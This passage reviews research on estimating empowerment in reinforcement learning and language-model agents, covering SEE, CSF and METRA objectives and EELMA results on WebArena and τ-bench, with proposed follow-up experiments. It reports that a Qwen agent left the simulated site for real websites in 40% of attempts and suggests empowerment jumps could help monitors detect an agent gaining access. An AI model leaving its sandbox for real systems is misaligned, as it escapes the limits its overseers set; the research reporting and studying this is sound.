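Some of the baselines' failures clearly come from estimation rather than from the lack of a closed-loop definition. Ji, Lin and colleagues first tried the baselines on a pendulum and on a ball in a box, where the most empowered states are upright and in the centre. LatentGCE found both and VIM found neither. The two methods use the same open-loop definition, so the definition can't be why VIM failed. In AntSoccer, the LatentGCE agent sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ball can move in fewer directions whether or not the robot watches it.

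If the physics simulation adds no randomness, the open-loop and closed-loop values should also be the same for the same outcome and horizon. Closed-loop skills may still have helped SEE, because a policy that reacts to a stumble is probably easier to learn than a fixed sequence of 100 joint movements. But that advantage in learning wouldn't show that the two definitions assign different amounts of control to a state. Craftax, which has roaming enemies, would have been a better place to look for such a difference, but Ji, Lin and colleagues didn't run the baselines there.

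The methods also differ in their learning algorithms and in how they explore, and Ji, Lin and colleagues wrote their own versions of both baselines because complete code wasn't available. To isolate the effect of the closed-loop definition, one could run SEE with skills that receive only their starting state as input, with everything else unchanged. None of the published variants does this.

The variants do show how much depends on the estimator:

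- **The form of the classifier.** SEE's classifier first turns each state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), then compares the skill's label with the change in φ. A more flexible network gave higher empowerment estimates in Ant, but the robot ended up far from the centre. In AntSoccer, the skills took the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for standard SEE.
- **Separate training.** If the skills always start from the initial state, they can't measure empowerment elsewhere. The potential policy then failed to reach the centre in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench.
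- **What the classifier learns from.** Empowerment is information about the skill given the state where it started. In Ant, a classifier trained on exactly this quantity learned to exploit tiny differences, which raised the estimate while the robot hardly moved.

To avoid the last problem, SEE uses I(Z;S,S₊) in the robot environments, where S is often a state partway through a skill. By the chain rule this equals I(Z;S) + I(Z;S₊|S), so it also includes the information the robot's current state gives about its skill. The estimate is useful for training, but it isn't strictly a lower bound on empowerment. In Craftax the same substitution made the estimates collapse, so Ji, Lin and colleagues used I(Z;S₊|S) there.

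A higher estimate of empowerment can therefore accompany worse behaviour, even under the same definition. For this reason, Ji, Lin and colleagues judge their agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball.

### Why information alone falls short

SEE builds on contrastive successor features (CSF), a skill-learning method from *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024). Zheng and colleagues asked whether mutual information was a good objective for learning skills. A competing method, METRA, had produced better results by replacing mutual information with a different measure of dependence. They showed that METRA's training is close to maximising a bound on mutual information, except that the reward for the skills leaves out part of the bound.

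The full bound rewards a skill for matching its own label and subtracts a penalty for matching labels in general:

zᵀ[φ(s′) − φ(s)] − ln E_z′[ exp( z′ᵀ[φ(s′) − φ(s)] ) ].

METRA and CSF use only the first term as the reward. When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back, CSF failed to discover skills for a simulated ant.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are two skills, labelled +1 and −1, and φ is a position on a line. Each skill moves the agent a distance d in its own direction:

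| distance d | first term only | full bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.000 |

Once an observer can easily tell the two skills apart, the full bound gives the agent almost no extra reward for going further. The first term keeps growing with distance, so an agent rewarded with that term alone explores. Zheng and colleagues interpret this simplified reward as a bound on one mutual information minus another, so they still count CSF as an information-based method. However, the reward no longer measures how many bits the skill transmits.

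To get both exploration and a usable estimate of empowerment, SEE leaves the penalty out for the first 30% of training, then phases it in until 80%. In Craftax, the agent trained without the penalty throughout got the most achievements, more than nine. But its final values no longer estimated a bound on empowerment, so it was not being trained for empowerment as Ji, Lin and colleagues define it. Including the penalty from the start led to far fewer achievements.

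Zheng and colleagues also tested whether skills learned without goals help agents reach goals. They used six simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a robot in a kitchen, with ten training runs per method. For each goal, CSF and METRA pick the skill whose label points from φ(s) towards φ(g). All the methods did about equally well on the cheetah, while CSF and METRA outperformed the others on the humanoid. CSF beat METRA on the ant but did slightly worse than METRA on the humanoid, the four-legged robot and the kitchen task.

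This supports the claim that such skills help agents reach goals. But Zheng and colleagues compare whole methods and don't report whether skills that carry more information reach goals more often.

Zheng and colleagues score an agent by the share of steps it spends at the goal, which is close to the persistent-goal criterion. Earlier work counted an attempt as a success if the agent reached the goal at any step, which is an opportunity window without discounting. The choice matters for objective controllability because, as they point out, an agent that overshoots the goal can score well on the earlier measure and badly on theirs. They don't test whether different training objectives suit the two scores.

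*Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) links empowerment more closely to goals by treating training to reach goals as a way of maximising a bound on empowerment. The program learns how precisely the agent can reach a goal in each dimension, and requires less precision where the agent is less reliable. The paper tested this on a point pushed around by wind, where the agent could control some dimensions but not others. The method can show which goals are attainable, but the paper didn't compare two measures of control.

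### Empowerment and task success in the same agents

The most direct evidence on whether empowered agents are also successful comes from language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes using empowerment to evaluate agents without writing a set of tasks for every ability. It measures effective empowerment as the information that an agent's current action carries about the state at a random later time, averaged over the states the agent visits. This follows the measure that Myers and colleagues used for their assistant.

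EELMA turns text into lists of numbers and learns two scores. One measures how well a later observation fits the current observation and action, and the other measures how well it fits the current observation alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Unlike the classifier bound, this estimate can be too high as well as too low, and it can be negative.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting transitions. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions so that one state could appear as many different texts, the typical error in the grid world was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

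In these games, changes that helped an agent usually raised its empowerment too. Without the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Empowerment tended to rise when agents had more of their previous steps in memory.

In the more realistic test, four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) carried out tasks on four sites in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Within three of the sites, empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing sooner, but each of these correlations was based on only four models. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If there were no relationship, sixteen independent pairs would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in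 seven.

The result also depends on how one scores success. On the simulated Reddit site, the three OpenAI models had these results:

| | tasks completed | discounted reward | empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. It took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward. The figures that Song and colleagues list for these three models on all four sites give a rank correlation of 0.43 between empowerment and discounted reward, but only 0.10 between empowerment and the share of tasks completed. Twelve pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that this form of empowerment is more closely related to how quickly an agent finishes than to whether it finishes.

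Song and colleagues report several exceptions. On the shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated. The researchers suggest that the agents could navigate well enough but failed at reasoning about prices. On the Reddit site, Qwen had high empowerment given its poor results, because in 40% of its attempts it left the simulation for real websites. This gave it plenty of control over what it saw next, but that control didn't help with the task.

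The third exception came from τ-bench, a test in which agents act as customer service staff and use software tools. For airline tasks, the three sizes of Qwen model had 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. For retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid request and got many kinds of error message back, so their actions had distinguishable effects, but these were useless for the tasks.

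Empowerment still did better than simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. In WebArena, the best of these measures had a correlation of 0.16 with reward. In τ-bench, the correlation was −0.71 for the variety of states visited and +0.71 for empowerment, although with only six pairs.

Empowerment may be more useful for finding important moments within a single run. Song and colleagues changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second value shows how much error to expect, but the difference between the two is much larger than chance would explain. Someone monitoring an agent could use a jump like this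 to notice that it had gained access to something, without listing every kind of access in advance.

### The missing comparisons

No published experiment seems to compare empowerment with C* in learning agents, or to test the match between skill objectives and goal criteria that Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues predict. Their general definition of C* dates only from May 2026.

The text games of Song and colleagues would be a good starting point for the first comparison because they are small enough for exact calculation and the agents already pursue randomly drawn goals. One could also measure each agent's goal sensitivity from the same recordings.

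The games would need noise, because without it empowerment and C* rank states identically under exact timing. The experimenter could make some moves unreliable, find pairs of states that the two measures rank in opposite orders, and start agents from both states in each pair. For an ideal agent with a single random goal and a fixed deadline, C* predicts success by definition, so the result is already known. It is an open question whether C* still predicts success better than empowerment when the agents are imperfect, the measures are learned estimates, or the tasks reward several states at once.

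To test the predicted match, one would train three sets of skills that differ only in the classifier's input: the state at step K, the state at a random stopping time, or the whole path. One would then test each set on the same goals under exact timing, persistent goals and opportunity windows. In theory, the first set should do best under exact timing and the second under persistent goals, with no clear favourite for opportunity windows. The environment should have unreliable actions and no way to wait in place. Otherwise, one policy may be best under several criteria, and a mismatch would not reduce performance. The experimenter should also record how evenly the skills are used over the full set of goals.
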